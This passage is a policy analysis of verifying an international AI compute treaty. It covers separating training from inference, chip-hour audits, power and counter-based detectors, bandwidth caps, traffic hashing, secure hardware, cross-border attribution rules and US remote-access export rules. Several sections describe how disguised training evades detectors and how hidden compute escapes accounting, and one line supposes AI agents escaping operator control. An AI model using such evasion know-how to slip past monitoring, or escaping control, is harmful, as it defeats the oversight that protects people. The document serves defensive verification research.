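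This is an official measure of inference, but the number of chips it implies depends heavily on assumptions about model size and utilisation. If each token passes through a model with 100 billion active weights, 140 trillion tokens a day come to about 1e28 FLOP a year. At 30% utilisation, that would occupy roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing the active weights to 10 billion lowers the figure to 55,000, while reducing utilisation to 10% instead raises it to 1.6 million. Based on the smuggling estimates given earlier, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, so the official count is consistent with inference using anywhere from 3% to 80% of them. To narrow this range, the agency would need to record which models process the tokens and on what hardware.

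### A country with a million chips

Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents, divided as the world's seem to be, with about 400,000 used by leading developers and 600,000 by everyone else. For the developers, a defensible range for inference's share is 36% to 60%. The low end comes from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and the high end comes from an even split between inference and other work, plus Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models. Applying these shares to chips assumes that a dollar buys as much chip time for inference as for other work.

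For the other 600,000 chips, the data are consistent with any inference share from zero to 100%. Neither extreme is likely, because the chips' users include both small developers that mostly do research and large services that mostly run finished models. A reasonable guess is between a third and 90%.

| Case | Developers' chips on inference | Other chips on inference | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
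| Lowest that the data allow | 144,000 | 0 | 144,000 | 14% |
| Low but plausible | 144,000 | 200,000 | 344,000 | 34% |
| High but plausible | 240,000 | 540,000 | 780,000 | 78% |
| Highest that the data allow | 240,000 | 600,000 | 840,000 | 84% |

If the account counted only the chips used for training, this country's total would be between 220,000 and 656,000 in the plausible cases, a threefold difference. Its government could report the lower number, and nobody could refute it from published information.

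The range also depends on the definitions used. In the low plausible case, the developers have 256,000 chips left for research and training. If half of that chip time went to rollouts, synthetic data and research agents, classifying compute by physical type would count another 128,000 chips as inference and raise the share from 34% to 47%. If the account measured operations instead of chips, with the utilisation rates assumed above, the two plausible cases would be 12% and 47%.

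A country with no leading developers would be even harder to assess, because all of its chips would belong to the group about which the least is known.

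## Telling training from inference in a country's chip stock

Even plausible estimates of inference's share in a country with a million chips range from about a third to almost four fifths. To narrow that range, a treaty body would have to find out what the chips are used for. A chip count does not help, because most AI chips can both train and run models, and an operator can switch them between the two within hours. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it did this every day, using its servers to answer users in the daytime and moving some of them to research at night, when demand was low.

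Suppose a country moved half of its million chips to training for eight hours every night. An inspector who came at noon would find no chips training, and one who came at midnight would find half of them training. Over the whole day, training would use one sixth of the available chip time (0.5 × 8 ÷ 24). The chips, buildings and owners would be the same at both visits, so inspectors would have to observe the chips over time to measure that share.

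### Chips designed for inference

Training and inference would be easier to tell apart if inference had its own chips, because inspectors could then sort a country's stock by type. Google and Nvidia have both announced chips aimed mainly at inference, but such chips may still be able to train less efficiently. If a country had 500,000 inference chips that trained at a fifth of an H100's speed, it could complete a training run of 1e26 FLOP in about 19 days. A treaty could safely exempt inference chips only if they could not train at any useful speed.

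Inference-only chips are still mostly an idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), lists them among the technologies whose development would have to start early. The chips would also take years to make a difference, since the world already has millions of general-purpose chips.

Once they existed, inference-only chips would limit the share of a country's chips that could be used for training. If 300,000 of a country's million chips could not train, that share could be at most 70%, though the other 700,000 could be running any mix of training and inference. The limit would apply only to training in the physical sense, because inference-only chips could still generate rollouts for training.

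### The chip-hours argument

For general-purpose chips, most proposals rely on accounting for chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the entries, add up the chip-hours they have verified as harmless, and subtract these from the total. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, they can conclude that none took place, even without knowing what the chips did in every hour.

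A million H100-equivalents provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. Inspectors should assume that a cheat would use the chips efficiently, so the table is based on 8-bit operations and 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range.

| Forbidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the year's total | Share that inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP | 117 million | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 1e26 FLOP | 23 million | 0.27% | 99.73% |
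| 1e25 FLOP | 2.3 million | 0.027% | 99.973% |
| 1e24 FLOP | 230,000 | 0.0027% | 99.9973% |

The register should also include idle time, because a chip the operator lists as idle could be training. Inspectors can make the task easier by excluding chips that could not take part in a large run. If they could rule out 600,000 of the million chips, the remaining 400,000 would have 3.5 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 1e26 FLOP would need 0.67% of those hours, compared with 0.27% of the hours for all million chips.

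Inspectors could check a random sample of entries instead of every chip-hour. The chance of finding at least one false entry follows the formula for repeated sampling, with the share of false entries in place of the chance of success. A hidden run of 1e26 FLOP would make 0.27% of the entries false, and checking about 1,100 random chip-hours would give a 95% chance of finding it. For a run of 1e24 FLOP, inspectors would need to check about 112,000 chip-hours, or 13 chips running for a year. In practice, they would have to check larger units, because big jobs run on thousands of chips at once and nobody can repeat one chip's hour in isolation. The amount of checking would still be small compared with the stock.

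The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognise a false entry when they check one and that the register includes every chip. Both assumptions are much harder to satisfy than the sample size. A hidden stock of 290,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest of the estimates given earlier for chips smuggled into China, would provide 2.5 billion chip-hours a year, over a hundred times what a run of 1e26 needs.

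*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is and follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips exist. The methods below deal mostly with known data centres.

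### Operators' declarations

The cheapest source of information is the data operators already collect. Cloud companies record the chips each customer rents, the hours, the power and the network traffic for billing and catching fraud. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this method as ready to use. The records show who rented how much, and inspectors could use this to guess at the purpose. But they leave out chips that companies or ministries run for themselves, and nobody combines the records of different cloud companies.

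Companies that sell access to models also count the tokens in every request. A treaty body could compare these totals with the number of chips a company says are serving customers, but the comparison would be rough. On the figures given earlier for recent Nvidia chips, producing a billion tokens per second takes about 170,000 chips if the inputs are short and 6.8 million if they are very long. Unless a company also reported the length of its inputs, it could use its token count to justify almost any number of chips.

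The main weakness is that outsiders cannot test the declarations. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, without independent technical checks.

### Power and activity signals

A chip's electricity use changes with its work. Each round of training ends with an update to the weights, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no such step. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and everything else with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

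The chips' built-in counters offer similar information without extra equipment. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of other work for training. Reading the counters doesn't slow the chips down or expose anyone's code or data. But the operator controls the chips, so a treaty body could trust the readings only if the hardware protected them from tampering.

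An outside probe avoids that problem, but it requires physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another way to avoid it, using timing and memory measurements on chips whose own counters can't be trusted. These measurements track how busy a chip is, so they might help to check declared idle time.

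Both classification studies also tested their methods against operators who try to hide training. On the hardest-to-recognise disguised work, Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp detected their hardest case 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule specifically for detecting the weight update. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. That slowdown would be expensive for a company, but a state that wanted a forbidden model badly enough might accept it.

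Software that learns from examples of cheating can fail when the cheating is new, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used examples of permitted work instead. The inspector records the chip's supply current during that work and afterwards flags anything that looks different. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes in a day of continuous monitoring, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it, and the model in the experiment had only 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models.

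This method depends on the first recording. If inspectors accidentally leave out a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms and they soon notice, but if someone has corrupted the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test for corruption by running known training. In Kimpson's experiment, a sound monitor flagged all of this training and one faulty monitor flagged 0.17%. The test does not reveal every kind of corruption.

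False alarms become a serious obstacle when many chips are monitored. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If a million chips each had such a monitor and the rate stayed the same, inspectors would receive about 2.7 million false alarms a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms raised together by groups of chips, which nobody has yet tried on a real cluster.

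Metering a whole data centre would take far fewer sensors. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An ordinary meter is good enough if it takes at least two readings per second and averages over no more than half a second.

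The best disguise in the study hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs, and in small-scale tests the disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. These results are encouraging for inspectors, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre. The meter would also flag other work with a similar rhythm, and the study did not cover training that does not proceed in step across the chips.

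None of these experiments shows that the signals would still work against a government with its own chip engineers. Such a state could disguise its workloads, and the published tests cover only the disguises that a few researchers thought of. Reinforcement learning weakens the signals even when nobody is cheating, because a chip generating rollouts is running inference.

### Limits on bandwidth

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical, rather than watch for them, by limiting *bandwidth*, the amount of data that can pass between groups of chips each second. A training run across many groups has to exchange weight updates repeatedly, while a text service only has to pass words in and out. Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits especially promising, and give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside.

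The difference in traffic is enormous. Suppose the 128 chips are GB200s, each writing 5,600 tokens per second and reading eight tokens for every one it writes. At four bytes per token, the whole group needs about 26 megabytes per second:

128 × 5,600 × 9 × 4 ≈ 26 million bytes per second

A full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it through the same link would take more than two hours, whereas large training runs normally exchange updates about once a second. The group could still serve a very large model, since Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 such chips.

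According to Scher and Thiergart, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They would need access to the building to check that nobody adds a cable. Services that handle video or large files would perform worse, and an operator would have to divide its data centres into small groups, which would make them less flexible.

Researchers keep finding ways to train across distant chips with less communication, so a limit that works today might be too loose in a few years. The limit also doesn't prevent training inside a group. At 30% utilisation, 128 GB200s can do about 6.2e24 operations in a year. They would need 16 years for a run of 1e26 FLOP but only two months for one of 1e24, the training cap in MIRI's proposed agreement.

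### Network records and re-running

Inspectors could also keep a record of everything that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and calculates a *hash* of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data's contents. The operator keeps the data and inspectors receive only the hashes.

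Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same output. If the results match, the inspectors can infer that the declared work accounts for the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1% of the records, however much traffic there is.

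A demonstration device, which so far exists only as a design, is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Running the system would cost much more, because the operator has to store the traffic for as long as the treaty requires. Chatbots often send each token in a separate wrapper of about 200 bytes. At 5,600 tokens per second per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce almost 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of traffic a day before compression.

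The records don't show what happens inside the data centre. An operator could still train a model there, and the device is meant to stop the trained model from leaving unnoticed through the cables. That is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to sell the model elsewhere, but less of an obstacle for a state that is content to run it where it was trained. Even then, the model's answers would have to pass through the device.

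Re-running is itself difficult. The same model can give slightly different output on the same input because chips can add up numbers in a different order, and inspectors have to tell these differences from cheating. They also need a facility that both sides trust with secret models and customer data, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

### Secure hardware attached to chips

The most direct method would be for the chips to record their own use. H100s already have counters for their arithmetic operations, but engineers built these to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's internal software. One design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which deducts the work done from an allowance. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

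Another design, FlexHEG (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts a processor next to the AI chip in a sealed case. The processor monitors all data going into and out of the chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. This would give inspectors much better evidence than a power reading, and the operator would not have to show them the model. If someone opened the case, the device could destroy the chip.

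Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and that operators could add it to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the hardware to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Nobody has published how much a processor that checks all the data would slow the chip down.

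Who makes the hardware also matters, because a state would have to trust that the security processor has no hidden weakness a rival could exploit, and most of the chip designers are American. Ansari argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which requires that tampering leave evidence, not that it be impossible.

### Physical inspection and staff

Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips, install cameras and check that nothing leaves the building. These visits would establish the chip total that the chip-hours argument needs. Several of the other methods also require visits, because someone has to fit the probes and look for extra cables. But visits would reveal almost nothing about what a chip is doing, since a rack looks the same in training and inference.

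People are a better source on that point. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and the others are security features in the chips, network taps and sensors such as power meters. Each layer would give separate evidence, so a country that cheats would have to defeat all of them. The methods that rely on people need no new technology, but they work less well when few people know about a violation or when those people are loyal. A government can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk.

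Every method that involves visits also has a political drawback. A state might accept inspectors in commercial data centres but refuse them entry to military ones, where the treaty's other members would most want to look.

### Readiness against a state

Methods for overseeing inference services are further along than those for overseeing chips. In September 2026, Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of finished models. Fifteen, including counting tokens, identifying customers and limiting how fast they can send requests, already have a commercial technical basis. Two could follow within two to three years, two need more research, and one is speculative. That last one, measuring the energy and cost of each inference, is close to what a national account would need.

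Those ratings cover whether the technology exists. Ansari separately rated how well each mechanism would hold up against different opponents. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, and three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate when a highly capable state runs the models itself, though three offer partial protection. Most of the mechanisms are features of commercial services, which a state doesn't need if it runs its own machines.

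The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. The conclusion about states hardly depends on the exact ratings, because a token count from Anthropic or Google cannot include a model that a defence ministry runs in its own building. An account built on these mechanisms would be most accurate for open commercial markets and least accurate for the governments a treaty most needs to bind.

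### Detecting a run and measuring a share

Nearly all of this research is about whether inspectors could catch a forbidden training run. A national account that treats training and inference differently requires the percentage of the chips' work that goes to each, which is harder to determine than whether a forbidden run took place.

At the bottom of Rahman and Tajdari's range for the hardest cases, a check recognises a disguised run only 43% of the time. If inspectors check such a run ten times and the checks are independent, they have only a 0.4% chance of missing it every time (0.57^10). The checks would not be fully independent, since a disguise that works once may work again, but repeated checks can still strongly deter disguised runs even when each check is unreliable.

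Now suppose a country spends 40% of its chip time on training and disguises all of it equally well. The detector also mistakes 3% of inference for training, so it reports a training share of:

0.40 × 43% + 0.60 × 3% ≈ 19%

If the inspectors correct this figure using the error rates for undisguised work, they get about 17%, less than half the true share. They would probably realise that the country was doing some training, but they would count far too little of it.

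In the facility-meter study's simulated data centre, small training and fine-tuning jobs made up a tenth of peak power demand even when the main job was inference. The meter was designed to detect only whether the main job was training, so it could correctly give a negative result for a data centre that trains models all day.

Power meters also measure the total amount of computation poorly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, so the same energy use can correspond to very different amounts of computation. They calculated how much hidden work a power reading could not rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The upper limit was 1.16, and they constructed a case that reached 0.41. When inspectors could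 also re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059.

At full speed, a million H100-equivalents can do about 3.2e28 16-bit operations a year. Even this best case leaves 5.9% of that, or 1.9e27, which is enough for 18 training runs of 1e26 FLOP. The exact fraction might differ on newer chips, because the measurements come from A100s.

The methods compare as follows, assuming that the operator declares its chips honestly but may lie about their use.

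| Method | Evidence about a large forbidden run | Evidence about the training share |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' declarations | Weak without other checks | A precise figure that nobody can confirm |
| Sensors and counters on each chip | Strong in small experiments | Good if nobody disguises work, otherwise too low |
| Power meter for a whole data centre | Strong in simulations | Almost none |
| Bandwidth limits | Could make the run impractical | None, because groups can still train small models |
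| Network records and re-running | Strong if a trusted facility exists | Potentially good, from random samples |
| Secure hardware | Potentially the strongest | Potentially the best |
| Inspection and staff | Useful, especially if many people know | Rough estimates at most |

The chip-hours argument sets a ceiling on a country's training share. If inspectors have verified 60% of the country's chip-hours as inference, its training share is between zero and 40%. To rule out a single run of 1e26 FLOP, they would have to reduce the unverified share to 0.27%. An unverified share of several percentage points would be acceptable in a national account, so in this respect measuring a share is easier than ruling out a run.

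A random sample of 3,200 chip-hours from the whole stock would be enough to estimate the training share to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence, if inspectors could correctly identify the work in all of them. If they could not identify a fifth of the sample, the possible range would widen by 20 points, and a larger sample would not remove those 20 points. The unidentified hours would probably include the military and intelligence work that a state is least willing to explain.

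## Which state inference should be charged to

Even if inspectors knew how many chip-hours a data centre used for inference, they would still have to decide which state to charge for them. A German company can send a question to an American model that runs in Malaysia on chips owned by a Singaporean firm. Each of the four states has some control over what happens, and each can argue that the chip-hours should be charged to one of the others.

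Developers can also train models on chips they rent abroad, but few sites have enough closely linked chips for a large training run. Inference is easier to spread across countries because a copy of a finished model can fit on a single rack. An operator can keep copies in ten countries and send each request to whichever has spare chips.

Inference can also make better use of old and scattered hardware than training can. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, estimates that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the current generation's inference performance, because memory limits inference more than arithmetic does. An Alibaba Cloud researcher whom Somala cites observed that many of China's supposed clusters of 10,000 chips are really disconnected groups in different places. These groups are poorly suited to training leading models, but they can run finished ones.

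A state that wanted a lower total could therefore move its inference abroad more cheaply than its training. Whether this would lower its total depends on the attribution rule.

### Four rules for one data centre

Take a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents, all running inference. A Singaporean company owns the chips. The customers in this invented example are:

| Customers | Model they use | Chips |
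|---|---|---|
| American companies | American, closed | 40,000 |
| German companies | American, closed | 20,000 |
| A Chinese company | Its own | 25,000 |
| Malaysian companies and ministries | Chinese, open-weight | 15,000 |

Four simple rules would divide these chips among the five states as follows:

| Rule | Malaysia | Singapore | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
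| Chip owner's state | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model developer's state | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| User's state | 15,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |

The host rule needs the least data. Inspectors have to know how many chips are in the country and how much of their time goes to inference, but not who the customers are. The rule also suits risks that someone has to stop physically. If agents escape their operator's control, Malaysia can cut the power, whoever owns the chips. But Malaysia would take on duties for a data centre that does only 15% of its work for Malaysians, while the other states could lower their totals by renting abroad. Some countries might turn data centres away to avoid those duties, and a state outside the treaty could offer to take them.

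To charge inference to the owner's state, inspectors would have to trace ownership through company registers and accounts to the ultimate parent. Most of the world's inference would be charged to the United States, home of the five companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The American total would include inference that their chips in Europe and Asia run for local customers. Charging the owner's state fits the risk that someone suddenly redirects capacity, since the owner decides who may rent the chips and can refuse to renew a contract.

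It also gives companies a reason to put chips in the names of foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the licences required by US export controls. In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export-control agency, told exporters to keep seeking licences for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Data centres that had acted in good faith could keep using their chips until further notice, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

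The developer rule fits risks that come from the model itself, because the developer decides what the model can do and how firmly it refuses dangerous requests, and a fault in the weights appears in every copy. But operators would have to record which model handled each request, which China's official token count does not show. A state's total would also rise with every customer its developers won abroad, while a state that only bought access to foreign models would be charged nothing. Developers might respond by moving their headquarters to a state outside the treaty.

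Users choose the task, so the user rule fits deliberate misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, and the user's own police are often best placed to act. But the rule needs the most intrusive data, because cloud companies would have to identify each customer and its owners. Some already have to do this. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, since January 2026 American officials have considered exports of certain advanced chips to China case by case only if the parties meet conditions that include identity checks and safeguards on remote access. Honest companies would mostly pass such checks, but attackers have a strong incentive to use a reseller, a shell company or a stolen account, so the user rule would probably be least accurate for the uses that matter most.

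The word "user" is also ambiguous. The Chinese company in the example may use its 25,000 chips to run a chatbot for Indonesians. The chips count toward China's total if the user is whoever rents them, but toward Indonesia's if the user is whoever types the questions. The renter is easier to identify and controls more of the computation, while the person typing decides what each answer is for.

### Open-weight and cloud-hosted models

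The developer rule works worst for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot see who runs a copy or for what purpose, and cannot withdraw or fix it. In the example, China's total under the developer rule reaches 40,000 chips only if someone in Malaysia reports that local customers are using a Chinese model. Without that report, the total is 25,000 and the other 15,000 chips are not counted.

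A treaty body could estimate how many copies have been downloaded and charge them all to the developer's state. China would then be responsible for use that it could neither see nor stop, perhaps for years after the developer had closed. If downloaded copies were not charged to the developer's state, a government could lower its total by encouraging its companies to publish their weights, which would also make the models available to criminals.

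Charging the developer's state once, at release, for what the model can do would avoid both problems. After that, the host's or user's state would be charged for the chips that run the copies. This fits the developer's control over the model, which largely ends with the decision to publish. Somala similarly sees an American company's release of an advanced open model as a transfer of technology to China, if China has nothing as good, and as a shift in the competition from building models to running them. Modified copies would still be hard to assign, because a Malaysian ministry that retrained the Chinese model would also have shaped the result.

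Closed models raise a different question when cloud companies host them, which is whose compute to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the developer may earn money from these chips but be unable to switch them to research. Epoch AI found the question debatable and followed the companies' own accounting, so it counts these chips for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which did not. Before 2026 OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of its models, and since April 2026 it has received no share. The choice could change the developers' totals by around 10% to 25%.

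The choice of test would hardly change a national total for these companies, because all of them are American. But in the Malaysian data centre, it could move 60,000 chips from one state's total to another's. If the Singaporean owner pays for the chips and decides how many of them run the American model, Epoch AI's approach would assign them to Singapore, while a test based on who made the model would assign them to the United States. The two companies could also shift the chips between those totals by changing which of them pays for the chips.

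### Double counting and gaps

None of the four rules covers every kind of control, so a treaty might combine them. Applying all four in full would count a data centre's 100,000 chips as 400,000. That need not be unfair by itself, because if every chip in the world counted four times, each state's share of the world total would be the same as if each rule assigned a quarter of every chip. With quarters, Malaysia would be charged with 28,750 of the data centre's chips, Singapore and the United States with 25,000 each, China with 16,250 and Germany with 5,000. The drawback is that Malaysia, the only state that can cut the power directly, would be charged with less than a third of the data centre.

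The distortion is worse if a treaty charges each state once for any chip it has some connection to. The treaty would charge Malaysia and Singapore for 100,000 chips each, the United States for 60,000, China for 40,000 and Germany for 20,000, a total of 320,000. An identical data centre in Texas, owned by an American company and running an American model for American customers, would add only 100,000. Cross-border inference would count more than three times as much as the same work at home, whether or not it was more dangerous.

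Gaps appear when states use different rules. Malaysia could choose the owner rule while the other four choose the host rule. Each would then correctly report zero under its own rule, leaving all 100,000 chips uncounted.

Trade statistics already contain a large mismatch of this kind. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) found in *No Red Flags* that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, whereas China records the country where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. Nanos and colleagues see the mismatch as evidence of chip smuggling, though the customs category also includes ordinary servers that American export controls do not cover.

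### The comparison with carbon

Climate policy involves a similar choice. Under the United Nations climate convention, countries report the greenhouse gases emitted on their own territory. Economists also calculate emissions by consumption, which assigns them to the country that finally uses the product. If a Chinese mill makes steel for cars that Germans buy, the territorial method assigns the mill's emissions to China and the consumption method assigns them to Germany. The host rule resembles the territorial method, and the user rule resembles the consumption method. Relocation is a problem in both fields, since a factory can also move to a country with looser limits, but moving a factory takes far longer than rerouting a request, which takes seconds.

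The comparison with carbon emissions fails because equal amounts of inference can do very different amounts of harm, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from and whatever it was for. Charging inference to the user's state therefore does not simply move a fixed quantity of harm from one state to another.

Consumption figures for carbon also rely on trade records. Steel passes through customs, and economists can estimate the emissions from making it without questioning the buyer. A model's answer crosses the border as encrypted text, and no customs office records it. Neither carbon method has a place for the model developer. The closest equivalent might be the firm that designed the steel mill, but the developer's decisions affect what each copy of the model will do for any user.

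States report emissions from the fuel used in international flights and shipping separately from their national totals, and have never agreed on how to divide them among countries. Cross-border inference could also be left out of national totals for lack of agreement, and for a country with few chips of its own, that might be most of the inference its people use.

Corporate carbon reports suggest a way to tolerate double counting. Companies use separate categories, or *scopes*, for their own emissions, those from the energy they buy, and those of their suppliers and customers. The same tonne can appear in several companies' reports, which is harmless as long as nobody adds the reports together. A treaty could likewise keep four separate totals and attach a different duty to each. Malaysia's 100,000 chips would determine how many inspections it must accept and how quickly it must be able to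 shut the site down, while the 60,000 chips running American models would determine how much testing the United States must require of its developers. Each state's duties would then match what it controls, but the treaty body would need the data for all four rules.

### The American rule on remote access

The United States has had to settle some of these questions in law. In 2009 its export-control agency concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. In August 2026 American officials were still working out how Chinese companies did this, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

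A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the opening. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China. The location of the customer's staff doesn't matter, so the rule covers a Chinese company's German subsidiary but not a German company's office in Shanghai.

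Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across linked ones. A chip's units are its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In the Malaysian example, the Chinese company's 25,000 chips are about 33 times the threshold. To keep that customer, the operator would have to obtain a licence within 90 days of the start of the rule. A data centre that had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips also needs a licence if it takes them on later.

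The rule also uses some host and owner attribution. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because American officials think that chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, so a host state could be penalised for what happens on its territory.

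The model's developer makes no difference. The Malaysian ministries that use a Chinese open-weight model do not count towards the threshold. The agency also removed an export-control category for model weights, part of a Biden-era rule it had never enforced.

The threshold also does not distinguish training from inference. The agency justifies it by the computing power needed for "training or running" advanced models, so inspectors do not have to tell the two apart. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so an operator that relies on the exemption still has to know what its customers use their chips for.

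A single threshold still restricts training more than inference. At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s would need about seven years for a training run of 1e26 FLOP. The same limit allows about 300 GB200s, which, using the earlier figures, could run about 1,200 agents with very long inputs or 50,000 short conversations at once. A hundred such sites could run a hundred times as many and stay below the threshold if they were not linked. Morrison Foerster defines linked sites as those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Separate copies of a finished model need much less of this coordination than a large training run does. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's view that Chinese laboratories may now train at home and run their models overseas.

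Nvidia's own policy is based on revenue share instead. The company has reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If revenue is proportional to chip use, the Malaysian data centre passes with 75% of its revenue from outside China, even though its Chinese customer has 25,000 chips. A company with 700 H100s and only Chinese customers would fail, though it would be below the government's threshold. A national account would need the number of chips Chinese customers use, because a quarter of a very large site can be more chips than all of a small one.

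The American rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the country and use them from abroad. A treaty that charged inference to the user's state would add those chips to China's total, while one that charged it to the host state would add them to America's.

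## Rules for counting inference, compared

Once a treaty body knows which chips to attribute to each state, it has to decide how much a chip used for inference should count compared with one used for training.

### A weight on inference

One formula covers the simplest rules:

count = S × [t + w × (1 − t)]

S is the state's chip stock, t is the share of chip time that goes to training, and w is the weight on all other chip time. Only training counts if w is 0, and every chip counts in full if w is 1. The formula separates only training from all other chip time, so idle chips get the same weight as chips that run models.

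The table gives the counts for three invented states in millions of H100-equivalents, with each state's share of the total. State A has 4 million H100-equivalents and uses half of their time for training. State B has 1 million and uses a tenth of their time for training, because its companies and ministries mostly run existing models. State C has 300,000 and uses all of their time for training.

| Weight on inference | State A | State B | State C |
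|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 (83%) | 0.10 (4%) | 0.30 (13%) |
| 0.22 | 2.44 (80%) | 0.30 (10%) | 0.30 (10%) |
| 0.5 | 3.00 (78%) | 0.55 (14%) | 0.30 (8%) |
| 1 | 4.00 (75%) | 1.00 (19%) | 0.30 (6%) |

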